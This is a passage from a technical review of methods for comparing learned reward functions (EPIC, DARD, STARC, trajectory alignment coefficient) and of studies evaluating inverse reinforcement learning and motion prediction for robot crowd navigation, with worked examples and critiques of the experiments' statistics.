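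This does not undermine the coffee results, because Bobu and colleagues' rewards depend on a single state. A shaping term depends on both the state the arm leaves and the one it enters, so their rewards cannot include one, apart from a constant that the rescaling removes. The problem arises when a reward depends on moves or actions, as many learned rewards do.

### The EPIC distance

Gleave and colleagues' distance, *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC), removes shaping before it compares anything. It converts each reward into a canonical form:

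C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, A, S′)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γE[R(S, A, S′)]

Here A is a random action, and S and S′ are states drawn independently from a chosen distribution. E[R(s, A, S′)] is the average reward for moves out of s. A high potential at s lowers this average and the reward for each move out of s by the same amount, so subtracting the average cancels the effect. The term for s′ cancels the effect of the potential at the state the robot enters, and the last term removes any constant.

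In the example, the shaped reward averages 2 for moves out of the start, 2 for moves out of the goal and −10 for moves out of the laptop position, or −2 overall. The canonical reward for moving from the start to the laptop is

3 + 0.5 × (−10) − 2 − 0.5 × (−2) = −3

which is the true reward. The other eight moves work out in the same way. The true and swapped rewards already average zero from every state, so their canonical forms are the same as the originals.

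EPIC then draws moves from a *coverage distribution*, which the experimenter chooses, and calculates the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over those moves. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The Pearson distance between two reward functions is 0 if they are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are exact opposites. Since correlation ignores scale and offset, doubling one of the reward functions does not change the distance.

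With all nine moves equally likely, the shaped reward has a correlation of 1 with the true reward and a distance of 0 from it. For the swapped reward, the products of the paired values average (0 + 0 + 9)/3 = 3. The true and swapped rewards both have a variance of 6, so their correlation is 3/6 = 0.5 and their distance is also 0.5.

| Measure | Shaped reward (harmless) | Swapped reward (harmful) |
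|---|---|---|
| Mean squared difference | 44 | 6 |
| The same after rescaling to 0–1 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Pearson distance without the canonical form | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| EPIC | 0 | 0.50 |

For rewards that depend only on the state, the canonical form adds nothing, and EPIC is the Pearson distance between the two sets of state rewards. Bobu and colleagues could have computed it from the same 10,000 states, but it would still have been sensitive to extreme values. In the earlier five-state example, the learned reward orders the states correctly and its only error is a value of 4 instead of 1, yet the correlation is 0.82 and the distance is 0.30.

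The result also depends on the coverage distribution. If that distribution never includes a move to the laptop, the true rewards in the sample are 0 and 3 and the swapped ones are −3 and 3. These are perfectly correlated, so EPIC gives the dangerous reward a distance of 0 from the true one.

### Learned rewards in two mazes

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on rewards learned for a simulated point that has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They used four learning methods. One fits a network to reward labels, and another learns from comparisons between trajectories. The other two are versions of adversarial IRL, which trains a reward and a policy together. The reward depends only on the state in one version and on both the state and the action in the other. A program with access to the true reward supplied all the training data.

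They computed the distances using three coverage distributions: moves by a random policy, moves by an expert policy, and a mixture of the two. They then trained new policies on each learned reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved, and scored them by the true reward. The second maze needed its own policies because a policy trained in the original would run into the moved wall.

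| Reward | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
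| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distances separated the good learned rewards from the bad ones in both mazes, although Gleave and colleagues computed them only from moves in the original maze. The distances are less useful for ranking the rewards within the good group. In the new maze, the reward learned from comparisons led to better policies than the true reward did, so some of the variation comes from training the policies. Four learned rewards that fall into two groups are also weak evidence of a general relationship, but the distance also tracked regret closely during reward training.

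Adversarial IRL trained policies alongside its rewards, and these policies did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. New policies trained from scratch on the same rewards did badly. Evaluating only the original policies would have missed this kind of failure, which also occurs in tasks where a robot physically assists a person.

Gleave and colleagues designed the last reward in the table to get a misleadingly good score from the distance. It equals the true reward almost everywhere but gives more reward at a "mirage" on the far side of the wall than at the goal. A policy trained on it goes to the mirage. Random movement rarely reaches that spot and the expert hardly ever does, so the reward scores near-perfectly under both of those coverage distributions. Only the mixture exposes the problem, because its moves often get past the wall and then stray from the path to the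 goal. Gleave and colleagues recommend a coverage distribution that is broad but limited to plausible moves, though this helps only if the experimenter has some idea of where the reward might be wrong.

They also prove an upper limit on regret. If a robot follows the best policy for the learned reward, it loses at most

16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ measures the overall size of the true rewards, D is the EPIC distance and K compares how often the best policies make any given move with how often the coverage distribution samples it. The limit is very loose. For the swapped reward, K is 9 and the limit is above 350, although the largest possible loss in the example is 12. Its value is that it shrinks to zero with the distance and applies to environments that nobody has tested.

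Gleave and colleagues' result is consistent with Wilde and Alonso-Mora's second theorem, under which a reward that works perfectly in training can fail almost completely in a new scene. The difference lies in K, because Gleave and colleagues require the coverage distribution to include every move the robot would make in the new scene, while Wilde and Alonso-Mora's training scene could contain no people at all.

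### Moves that cannot happen

EPIC draws S and S′ independently to compute the canonical form, so it evaluates the reward on moves between arbitrary pairs of states. All of these moves are possible in the three-state example, but most are impossible in a real room. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across the room. A network trained on real movements has no training data for such a move, so its output is more or less arbitrary. EPIC includes these outputs in the averages it subtracts.

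Gleave and colleagues included impossible moves deliberately, because a move that is impossible in one environment may be possible in another. Wulfe and colleagues reply that physics rarely changes between training and use. Their *Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance* (DARD) uses a model of the environment to generate the moves. The canonical form becomes

R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, A, S″)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γE[R(S′, A, S″)]

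where the model predicts S′ as the result of a random action in s, and S″ as the result of one in s′. The moves in the last term, from S′ to S″, may still be impossible, but the two states are at least close together. The rest of the calculation is the same as for EPIC.

Wulfe and colleagues compared the distances in two simulators. In Bouncing Balls, an agent must reach a goal without touching moving balls. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must bring its tip to a target. The table gives the distances computed on a random policy's moves, and the returns under the true reward for policies trained on each reward.

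| Reward | Balls: EPIC | Balls: DARD | Balls: return | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Shaped, with noise on impossible moves | 0.642 | 0 | 12.2 | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Learned from labels | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Learned from labels on random pairs of states | 0.014 | 0.012 | 11.9 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 80.4 |
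| Learned from comparisons | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

The reward learned from labels led to good policies in both simulators, but EPIC placed it far from the true reward. When Wulfe and colleagues trained the same kind of network on random pairs of states, including impossible transitions, the EPIC distance fell nearly to zero. This supports their explanation that the distance was large because EPIC evaluates transitions missing from the original training data.

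In Reacher, EPIC also ranked two learned rewards in the wrong order, placing the one that led to a return of 32.8 closer to the true reward than the one that led to 82.3. DARD ranked them correctly, but its distances of 0.064 and 0.050 barely indicate how much worse one policy would be. On transitions from an expert policy, DARD's gap was wider (0.251 against 0.184), while EPIC still ranked the two incorrectly.

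Wulfe and colleagues also calculated the Pearson distance without any canonical form. In Bouncing Balls, this distance was 0.642 for the merely shaped reward and between 0.642 and 0.668 for every learned reward. All the learned rewards had picked up the shaping from their training data, and it hid the differences between them. A measure that removes scale but not shaping can therefore be almost useless in practice.

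DARD needs a model of the environment. A learned model gave nearly the same results in most of the tests, but for a robot among people, the model would also have to predict what the people do. DARD is also weak on smooth tasks. If a robot moves only slightly at each step and its reward changes gradually, as with distance to a goal, all the moves DARD compares have nearly the same reward, so small errors in the network largely determine the result. Wulfe and colleagues advise against using DARD in such cases, which include many tasks for robot arms.

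### Bounds on regret in both directions

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object to both EPIC and DARD on theoretical grounds. Gleave and colleagues' limit on regret depends on the size of the rewards, which shaping can increase. Using the shaped reward in the three-state example as the ground truth would make the limit 2.5 times as high without changing the losses. Skalse and colleagues instead measure regret as a share of the *range*, the difference in true reward between the best policy and the worst. They prove that EPIC gives no limit on regret measured this way. Wulfe and colleagues did not derive a limit for DARD.

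STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances. Each one converts the rewards to a canonical form, divides them by their size and measures the difference. One canonical form replaces the reward for taking action a in state s by the expected value of

R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)

where S′ is the state that results from the action, and V(s) is the total reward the robot can expect from s if it follows some fixed policy, such as moving at random. For the shaped reward in the example, V is 0 at the start and the goal and −12 above the laptop. The move from the start to the laptop becomes 3 − 0 + 0.5 × (−12) = −3, which again recovers the true reward.

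Taking the expected value over S′ removes another harmless difference between reward functions. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 2 and 0 have the same effect on the choice of action as rewards of 1 and 1, but EPIC and DARD can count these rewards as different.

Skalse and colleagues prove that two fixed constants, U and L, exist for any STARC distance d. Whenever the learned reward rates one policy at least as highly as another, switching to it costs at most

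U × range × d

of true reward, and there is always some pair of policies for which the switch costs at least

L × range × d

The upper bound guarantees that a small distance means a small loss, and the lower bound ensures that a large distance always reflects a real disagreement. For example, the swapped reward is higher for hovering over the laptop than for waiting at the start, which leads to a loss of 6 points out of a range of 12.

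The lower bound means that, when the STARC distance is large, the learned reward would lead the robot to choose the worse of some pair of policies, but the robot may never face that choice. With the goal open, for example, the best policy for the swapped reward is also the best for the true one, so its regret is zero.

The lower bound is possible only because STARC applies to one particular environment. Gleave and colleagues note that no distance can provide one for all environments, since in some the robot's actions make no difference. Suppose a shelf above the laptop keeps the arm out of that space. The swapped reward then ranks all the remaining policies correctly, so its STARC distance is 0, while EPIC with all nine moves still gives 0.5. The STARC result is correct as long as the shelf stays in place. An owner who might move the laptop would be better off using EPIC, or a second STARC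 calculation for the rearranged desk, which Skalse and colleagues recommend for such cases.

The STARC paper compares 223 measures of the difference between reward functions on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the version of STARC that measures size and difference the same way. Changing how STARC measures size and difference raised its correlation to 0.873. These rewards were random, like Wilde and Alonso-Mora's weights, and not learned from people.

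In larger environments, experimenters have to estimate the distance from samples. In Reacher, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it at 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the correct value is 0. Their estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. They attribute the error to noise, which can only increase the estimate, and note that the rewards were still ranked correctly. As in the driving task, though, the ranking alone does not show how much reward a robot would lose.

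### A person's ranking instead of a ground truth

EPIC, DARD and STARC all measure a learned reward's distance from a known reward. For a robot in somebody's kitchen, nobody has written that reward down. Gleave and colleagues suggest two ways around this. Researchers could learn a substitute reward from a large amount of human data and use it to judge rewards learned from less. If the substitute is within 0.1 of the true reward, a learned reward within 0.2 of the substitute is within 0.3 of the true reward. But nobody can check the 0.1 without the true reward. Researchers could also look for clusters of similar rewards from different methods and treat agreement as a sign of accuracy, although methods that all lack the same feature would also agree.

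The *trajectory alignment coefficient* replaces the ground truth with a person's preferences between trajectories. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, define it as

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, Q is the number they put in opposite orders, X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward and Y the number tied only for the person. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Without ties, it is twice the share of correctly ordered pairs minus 1, so it carries the same information as the win rate that Hwang and colleagues used for the coffee mug.

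In Muslimani and colleagues' example, a car earns 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that crashes one time in ten earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points on average, so it ranks above staying parked, although most people would rather stay parked. The safe trip, staying parked, the crash and this policy form six pairs. The reward function ranks five of them as most people would and one the opposite way, so its coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

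Rescaling a reward doesn't change the coefficient, and neither does shaping, provided the trajectories in each pair start from the same state or the same mix of states. But the coefficient only covers the trajectories the person has ranked. If none of them goes near the laptop, it can't detect errors in how the learned reward treats the laptop, and EPIC has the same problem with the wrong coverage distribution. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend a varied set of trajectories, which they produced by partly training agents on different rewards. In their grid world, 12 trajectories gave nearly the same results as 1,200.

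In the same study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose between pairs of ready-made rewards for the grid world, in which an agent has to find food and water. They chose the reward that led to better policies 65 per cent of the time without the coefficients and 93 per cent of the time when they saw them. However, the ranking they were trying to satisfy came from the task's own score, the time the agent spends without hunger, and the same score determined which policies were better. The study therefore supports the coefficient as a way to predict performance on a known measure, but it did not involve an expert with her own preferences.

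In the follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), the preferences came from a real person, one of the researchers, who compared 148 pairs of video clips of a simulated lunar lander. Eleven other practitioners then adjusted the eight weights of a reward to match these preferences, six with the coefficient on screen and five without it. Policies trained on the finished rewards landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts for the group with the coefficient and 20 per cent for the group without it. The mean and standard error for the group without it imply that one of its five rewards worked nearly every time and the other four almost never did. If one more of those four had worked, the two groups' results would have been much closer.

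Muslimani and colleagues also turned the coefficient into a training objective. With the usual loss for learning from comparisons, answers that strongly contradict the reward continue to have a large effect on it, whereas with theirs they have little effect. This protects the reward from careless mistakes. However, the learner may also disregard answers that don't fit because a feature is missing, and a robot like the coffee arm would need to detect those answers.

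They tried this in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, learning rewards for aggressive and timid driving. As intended, the aggressive cars collided and left the track more often than the timid ones. They based the preferences on measured indicators such as collisions, and scored the result with the same kinds of indicators. The opponents were 19 computer-controlled cars, so no human driver had to share the track with an aggressive car.

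Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, use the coefficient to save training time in the same game. A language model writes a batch of reward functions from a description such as "win races while maintaining good sportsmanship". The researchers then use the coefficient to discard the reward functions that agree least with earlier preferences, and train policies with only the rest. The preferences come from a second model, which compares the cars' data and video footage. Ma and colleagues assume that such models can tell good driving from bad as well as people can. One of the researchers comments on only the best car of each round.

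## Crowd navigation: recorded pedestrians and a simulated passer-by

Researchers can test learned rewards for crowd navigation without a known reward or anyone to rank trajectories, because cameras and laser scanners have recorded many people walking through public places. They can infer a reward from some of these walks and check how well it predicts others. They can also put a simulated person in the robot's way and see whether the robot gets past. One of the two main experiments in this section uses recordings and the other uses a simulated person. Both report better results than a form of MaxEnt IRL.

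### A reward for each pedestrian

In *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds*, Chandra, Karnan and colleagues (2024) observe that people in a crowd want different things. One person hurries to her goal, while another keeps well clear of everyone. Chandra and colleagues describe ordinary MaxEnt IRL as assuming a single reward for all pedestrians. Their multi-agent version gives each pedestrian her own weights on three features: distance to the goal, distance to other people and the effort of changing course.

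The method starts with a guess at everyone's weights. It solves the resulting game, in which each person's best path depends on what the others do, and generates trajectories from the solution. It then adjusts one person's weights by matching feature counts, as in ordinary MaxEnt IRL. After generating new trajectories, it does the same for the next person, and continues until the weights stop changing.

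The calculation depends on how sharply a person's costs rise when she leaves her path, because this determines how much randomness to expect in her walking. Chandra and colleagues assume that everyone walks at constant velocity, but costs along nearly straight paths have almost no curvature, so the calculation breaks down. They fix this by adding a term to the diagonal of the matrix that describes the randomness, which slightly reduces accuracy.

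### Displacement error

Chandra and colleagues score a reward by generating paths that maximise it and measuring how far these are from the recorded paths. *Average displacement error* (ADE) is the mean distance between the predicted and the recorded position over all time steps. *Final displacement error* (FDE) is the distance at the last step.

Suppose a woman walks in a straight line at one metre per second for four seconds, and a model predicts 0.8 metres per second. After each second, the prediction is off by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 metres, so the average displacement error (ADE) is 0.5 metres and the final displacement error (FDE) is 0.8 metres. A prediction of 1.2 metres per second gives the same errors. But the slow prediction will make a robot overestimate the time it has to cross in front of her, while the fast one may make it wait unnecessarily.

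When pedestrians choose between routes, an impossible path can also have the same average error as a realistic one. Suppose half of all walkers pass a pillar 0.5 metres to the left of its centre and the other half pass 0.5 metres to the right. A model that always predicts the left path is right half the time and a metre off otherwise, so its average error is 0.5 metres. A model that predicts a path through the middle of the pillar is always 0.5 metres off, which gives the same average.

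Test probability would separate good models from bad ones here. A model that gives each side a probability of one half has a log-probability of −0.69 for every walker, while a model that puts almost all its probability on the middle path gives the actual walks a probability close to zero. Many prediction benchmarks instead let a model submit several guesses and count only the closest. With one guess for each side of the pillar, a model would have no error, but the guesses wouldn't show a robot which side to leave free. *Closing the Loop* (2025) describes this practice in research on self-driving cars, and criticises the assumption that better predictions automatically lead to better plans.

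### Results on the recordings

ETH and UCY are older recordings of pedestrians that researchers usually divide into five scenes. SCAND contains demonstrations by people who steered a robot through public spaces. Chandra and colleagues recorded Speedway themselves, with a laser scanner at a busy university intersection. The table gives the errors in metres.

| Recording | MaxEnt IRL, ADE | Multi-agent, ADE | MaxEnt IRL, FDE | Multi-agent, FDE |
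|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 0.76 | 0.39 | 1.48 | 0.71 |
| Hotel (ETH) | 0.68 | 0.13 | 1.74 | 0.18 |
| University (UCY) | 0.51 | 0.23 | 1.21 | 0.32 |
| Zara 1 (UCY) | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Zara 2 (UCY) | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| SCAND | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Speedway | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

On JRDB, another set of recordings made from a robot, the benchmark's own forecasting error fell from 4.25 to 2.64.

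The multi-agent method performs best on every recording, but its gain on Speedway is smaller than claimed. Chandra and colleagues report in their abstract a more than twofold improvement over single-agent IRL on Speedway, while their results show an improvement by a factor of 1.5 in ADE and 1.3 in FDE. The twofold improvement is on ETH and UCY, where the average ADE fell from 0.52 to 0.22. The small gain on Speedway also fits poorly with the explanation for why the method works. Individual rewards should help most in dense crowds where people constantly react to each other, and Chandra and colleagues collected Speedway for that reason, yet it has the smallest proportional gain in ADE of the recordings.

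Chandra and colleagues also compare their method with neural networks that forecast trajectories without inferring a reward. Their method ranked first on Speedway, with an ADE three centimetres lower than the next best. The table gives no range for any of these numbers, so it's hard to tell whether the three-centimetre lead would remain if the models were retrained.

It is also unclear which method was the baseline. The results table cites Gonon and Billard (2023), *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Pedestrian–robot Coordination*, but a figure cites the original 2008 algorithm. Gonon and Billard's method already plans the paths of everyone in a scene together, using one cost function for the whole group. If it was the baseline, the experiment compares shared weights with individual weights, and "single-agent" is a misleading name for the losing method.

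Gonon and Billard also counted collisions, which an average distance may not reveal. They trained on 22 short scenes from a shopping mall and tested on 99 from the ETH recordings. Predicting that each person keeps walking at a constant velocity produced 38 collisions. One of their two learned cost functions produced four and the other none, while the recorded people had two. They also used their method to steer a robotic wheelchair among real pedestrians, but evaluated these trips only qualitatively.

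### Twenty walkers in 500 scenes

Speedway's 500 scenes, each with three pedestrians, reuse the same 20 tracks. After filtering, Chandra and colleagues had five tracks for each of four walking directions. They combined every track from one direction with every track from two others, which gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 scenes for each of the four combinations of directions. Each track therefore appears in 75 scenes.

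They used 60 per cent of the data for training and 40 per cent for testing. If they split the scenes at random, almost every walk in the test set also appeared in the training set, with different companions. The test would show little about how well the method predicts a new person's walk. This would be the same kind of pseudoreplication as in the coffee experiments, but with 20 people instead of one expert.

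Because the tracks were combined afterwards, the three people in a scene also may not have been at the intersection at the same time. If they weren't, none of them was avoiding the other two, and the method would be inferring preferences about keeping a distance from people who were not there. ETH and UCY don't have this problem, so they are better evidence for the method even though their crowds are sparser.

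Low displacement error shows that a reward reproduces recorded walks, which is useful to a robot that has to anticipate people. But no robot moves in any of these tests, so they do not measure how well a robot would behave around pedestrians if it used the same reward to choose its own path.

### Pedestrians as a standard for robots

In *Sample Efficient Social Navigation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baghi and Dudek (2021) argue for treating pedestrians as the standard. Written rules for considerate walking tend to rely on fragile thresholds because the rules depend so much on the situation. Pedestrians already follow these rules, so a robot could learn a reward from them and act on it. Recordings also provide a standard without anyone having to invent a ground truth, and the people in them were going somewhere and had real reasons to avoid a collision.

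Baghi and Dudek put a simulated robot into the UCY recordings. For each of the 784 pedestrians in two test recordings, they removed that pedestrian, gave the robot the same starting point and destination, and replayed everyone else's movements. A robot trained with their method stayed closer to the removed person's path, intruded less on other people's space and reached the destination without a collision more often than one trained with a deep MaxEnt IRL method. A robot trained on a hand-written reward did worst.

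The replayed pedestrians do not react to the robot. They walk as if the removed woman were still there, so they usually leave a gap where she walked. If the robot stops to let somebody pass, a replayed walker who would have stepped around it in reality may hit it from behind, and the test counts this as the robot's failure. If the robot cuts in front of someone who would have had to break stride, that person walks on undisturbed in the replay. Replay therefore favours robots that stay close to the recorded path, and it can't measure how much trouble a robot causes.

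With either learned reward, the robot intruded on personal space less often than the recorded people did. Baghi and Dudek suggest that this is because friends walk close together, whereas the robot travels alone. The extra distance is an error if the robot should imitate people, but an improvement on human behaviour if it should respect personal space, and the recordings cannot be used to decide which standard is better.

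A robot can be much heavier than a person (one in a study described below weighs 227 kilograms), so people might well want it to keep more distance than a pedestrian does, or to go slower. Recorded walks also don't show how a robot's errand should change its behaviour, such as whether a robot carrying urgent medical supplies may hurry past bystanders.

### A doorway and a person who never backs off

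*Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kathuria, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated person. The robot and the person start on opposite sides of a narrow doorway, and each tries to reach the other side. The person never backs off, so the robot has to get through first or make room.

Human experts steered the robot through the doorway in 15 demonstrations, with seven combinations of starting points and goals. A neural network learned from these demonstrations to produce a reward map of the area, a grid of 60 by 60 cells, each ten centimetres wide. The network's input includes an image of the scene from above, the past paths of the robot and the person, the person's speed and heading, and the robot's goal. Every 0.2 seconds, the robot gets a new map and plans a path with a high reward. A conventional controller called ORCA (Optimal Reciprocal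 Collision Avoidance) then follows this path and avoids immediate collisions.

Fifteen demonstrations leave much of the grid unvisited. Kathuria and colleagues therefore made additional trajectories from each demonstration by moving the robot's start to six random nearby positions. This introduced noise, and neighbouring cells sometimes got very different rewards. A robot can get stuck on a cell that has a higher reward than all its neighbours.

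The *smoothing loss* is meant to remove such spikes. For each cell p and each neighbouring cell q, it adds

(r(p) − r(q))² · exp(−‖p − q‖² / 2σₛ²) · exp(−(r(p) − r(q))² / 2σ_c²)

to the ordinary loss of deep MaxEnt IRL. The first factor penalises differences in reward, and the second gives less weight to cells that are further apart. The third factor limits the penalty for large differences. With σ_c = 1, and leaving out the factor for distance, a difference of 0.5 between two cells costs 0.22, a difference of 1 costs 0.61, and a difference of 3 costs only 0.10. Training thus evens out moderate bumps and leaves steep edges alone, such as the one between the floor and a wall.

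Kathuria and colleagues tested the robot in 13 new episodes, with new starting points and goals but the same doorway. They ran each episode five times. They also tested deep MaxEnt IRL without the smoothing, ORCA with a shortest-path planner, and a version of ORCA with a rule for backing off. Under this rule, if the robot and the person have both moved less than ten centimetres in ten seconds, the robot returns to its starting point, waits for the person to pass and tries again.

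| Robot | Success |
|---|---|
| Deep MaxEnt IRL with smoothing | about 92% |
| Deep MaxEnt IRL | about 82% |
| ORCA with backing off | about 82% |
| ORCA | only in the 3 episodes without a deadlock |

The rule-based robot failed in two episodes because its starting point was in the person's way. When it succeeded, it took longer than the robots with learned rewards. In the episodes with a deadlock, the person's crossing took about 20 seconds longer and the robot's about 30 seconds longer. In one example, the robot with the smoothed reward reached its goal after 44 seconds and the rule-based one after 89.

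At least ten of those seconds come from the rule, which does nothing until both sides have been stuck for ten seconds. The learned robots waited to one side before the person arrived. An engineer could also write a rule to wait beside the door whenever someone approaches. That rule would have been a harder baseline to beat, since waiting is always correct when the other side never gives way.

### What 65 runs can support

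If the percentages stand for 60 and 53 successes out of 65, the results with and without smoothing differ by seven runs. By Fisher's exact test, chance would divide the 17 failures at least this unevenly between two equally reliable robots 12 per cent of the time, so the experiment does not establish whether the smoothing helped.

That calculation assumes the 65 runs are independent, which is optimistic. The rule-based robot had about 12 failures, and up to ten of them came from the same two episodes. If runs of the same episode tend to end the same way, the number of independent observations is closer to 13. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 83 to 97 per cent for 60 successes in 65 independent runs, but widens to about 67 to 99 per cent for 12 successes in 13.

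In three of the 13 episodes, the robot and the person don't get in each other's way and every method succeeds. In the other ten, the success rates are about 90 per cent with smoothing and 76 per cent without. These rates describe the difficult cases better, but the difference is still seven runs.

The runs do support the more modest conclusion that fifteen demonstrations were enough to teach the robot to wait for this person at this doorway. Plain ORCA got stuck in all ten episodes with a deadlock, while the robots that learned from demonstrations got through most of them. All the demonstrations and tests took place at that one doorway, so they give little evidence about doorways in general.

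The person's role is equally narrow. She shares the robot's space, unlike the replayed pedestrians, but she follows a script. A real person might step back and wave the robot through, and if the robot has only learned to wait, both could end up waiting. Success and completion time wouldn't show whether she understood why the robot had stopped, or whether it stopped uncomfortably close to her. Chandra and colleagues' recordings contain real human choices, but they don't show these things either.

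### Eighty people and five prediction models

Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, tested whether displacement error matters to the people around a robot. Pairs of participants built towers from coloured blocks at six small tables in an area 3.5 metres square, while a robot moved between the same tables. Forty people took part in Michigan with a slim robot of 25 kilograms, and forty in Toulouse with the one of 227 kilograms. Each pair completed five rounds. The robot used the same controller every time but a different way of predicting where people would go:

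- no prediction, with the robot taking no notice of people
- everyone stays where they are
- everyone keeps walking at the same velocity
- a neural network called the Human Scene Transformer
- CoHAN, a planner which assumes that people and robots cooperate to avoid each other.

Assuming constant velocity gave the lowest displacement error at both sites, 1.15 metres in Michigan and 0.93 in Toulouse, compared with 1.20 and 1.09 for the neural network. The same network had an average error of 0.24 metres on the recordings that Chandra and colleagues used. These results aren't fully comparable, partly because Stratton and colleagues used a single prediction for each person, whereas benchmarks often count the best of several. Still, the network had learned from people walking along a pavement, and its errors of over a metre among people reaching for blocks suggest that accuracy on recordings doesn't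 carry over to a small shared workspace.

Stratton and colleagues found no significant relationship between displacement error and participants' discomfort or how demanding they found the work. People moved more smoothly when the error was lower, but they and the team as a whole got slightly less done. The team was more productive with the robot that ignored people than with either of the two most elaborate models, but that robot caused more discomfort than the one with the neural network, so productivity alone would also have been a poor way to judge the robots.

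To explain the result, Stratton and colleagues grouped predictions with nearly the same displacement error and found that errors in speed and direction varied widely within each group, as in the example of the woman who walks faster or slower than predicted. They conclude that displacement error is not enough to pick the best predictions at current levels of accuracy. It might become informative if errors were much smaller.

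They also measured cooperation by calculating how much each side's movements helped prevent an approaching collision. The value is positive when a side moves out of the way and negative when it moves further into the other's path.

| Site | Robot towards people | People towards robot |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Toulouse | 0.18 | 0.02 |

At both sites, people did less to avoid the robot than it did to avoid them. In Michigan, they often ignored the small robot and reached around it. This makes Kathuria and colleagues' stubborn passer-by more plausible, at least in a tight space with a small robot. It also weakens the case for imitating recorded pedestrians. People in a recorded crowd make room for one another, so a robot that learns from them will sometimes overestimate how much room people will make for it. Stratton and colleagues suspect that the size of the robot explains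 part of the difference between the sites, but the participants and the countries also differed.

### Do other measures track people's ratings?

Displacement error is one of many measures. Two studies from 2025 compared people's ratings of robot trajectories with measures a computer can calculate.

In *Metrics vs Surveys*, Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025) recorded three runs of a real robot among people in each of eight situations, such as overtaking someone in a corridor. Seventy respondents watched the 24 runs as animations seen from above. They rated how unobtrusive, friendly and smooth the robot was, and how well it anticipated collisions. The researchers compared these ratings with 11 measures.

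Measures of distance matched people's ratings best. The closest distance to a person and the time the robot spent within people's intimate space correlated with ratings of unobtrusiveness, friendliness and anticipation. Only the time to reach the goal correlated sufficiently with ratings of smoothness, although the total change in the robot's heading ought to reflect smoothness too. Eleven measures and four ratings make 44 pairs, and about two of those would pass the usual significance threshold by chance.

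Trepella and colleagues also sorted the runs into two groups, once by the ratings and once by the measures. They compared the groupings with an index that is 1 for identical groups and about 0 for chance agreement. The index was −0.04 with all 11 measures and 0.54 with the best subset of five. They found that subset by trying all 2,047 possible combinations on the same 24 runs. A search that large can produce a good match by chance, so the result needs confirmation on new runs.

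In *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) collected 4,402 usable ratings, mostly of simulated trajectories. Raters watched an overhead video, read a description of the robot's errand and moved a slider between "extremely bad" and "extremely good". The table shows how some common measures correlate with the ratings of the test trajectories.

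| Measure | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Collisions with people | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| Closest distance to a person | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Largest number of people within 0.4 m | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| Shortest time to a collision | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Directness of the path | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Total change in heading | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Network trained on the ratings | 0.80 | 0.68 |

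None of the ordinary measures accounts for more than about 18 per cent of the variation in the ratings. Reaching the goal, which is close to Kathuria and colleagues' definition of success, accounts for 13 per cent. The closest distance to a person has a clear rank correlation with the ratings but almost no linear correlation. That would make sense if raters stop caring about distance once the robot is far enough away.

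The last row covers a network that Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues trained to predict the ratings from the whole trajectory and the robot's errand. Its scores depend on the errand in plausible ways. A slow robot gets almost no credit when fetching a fire extinguisher, and a fast one loses points when carrying samples of a deadly virus. However, removing information about urgency barely reduced the network's overall accuracy, while removing information about collisions or intrusions reduced it more.

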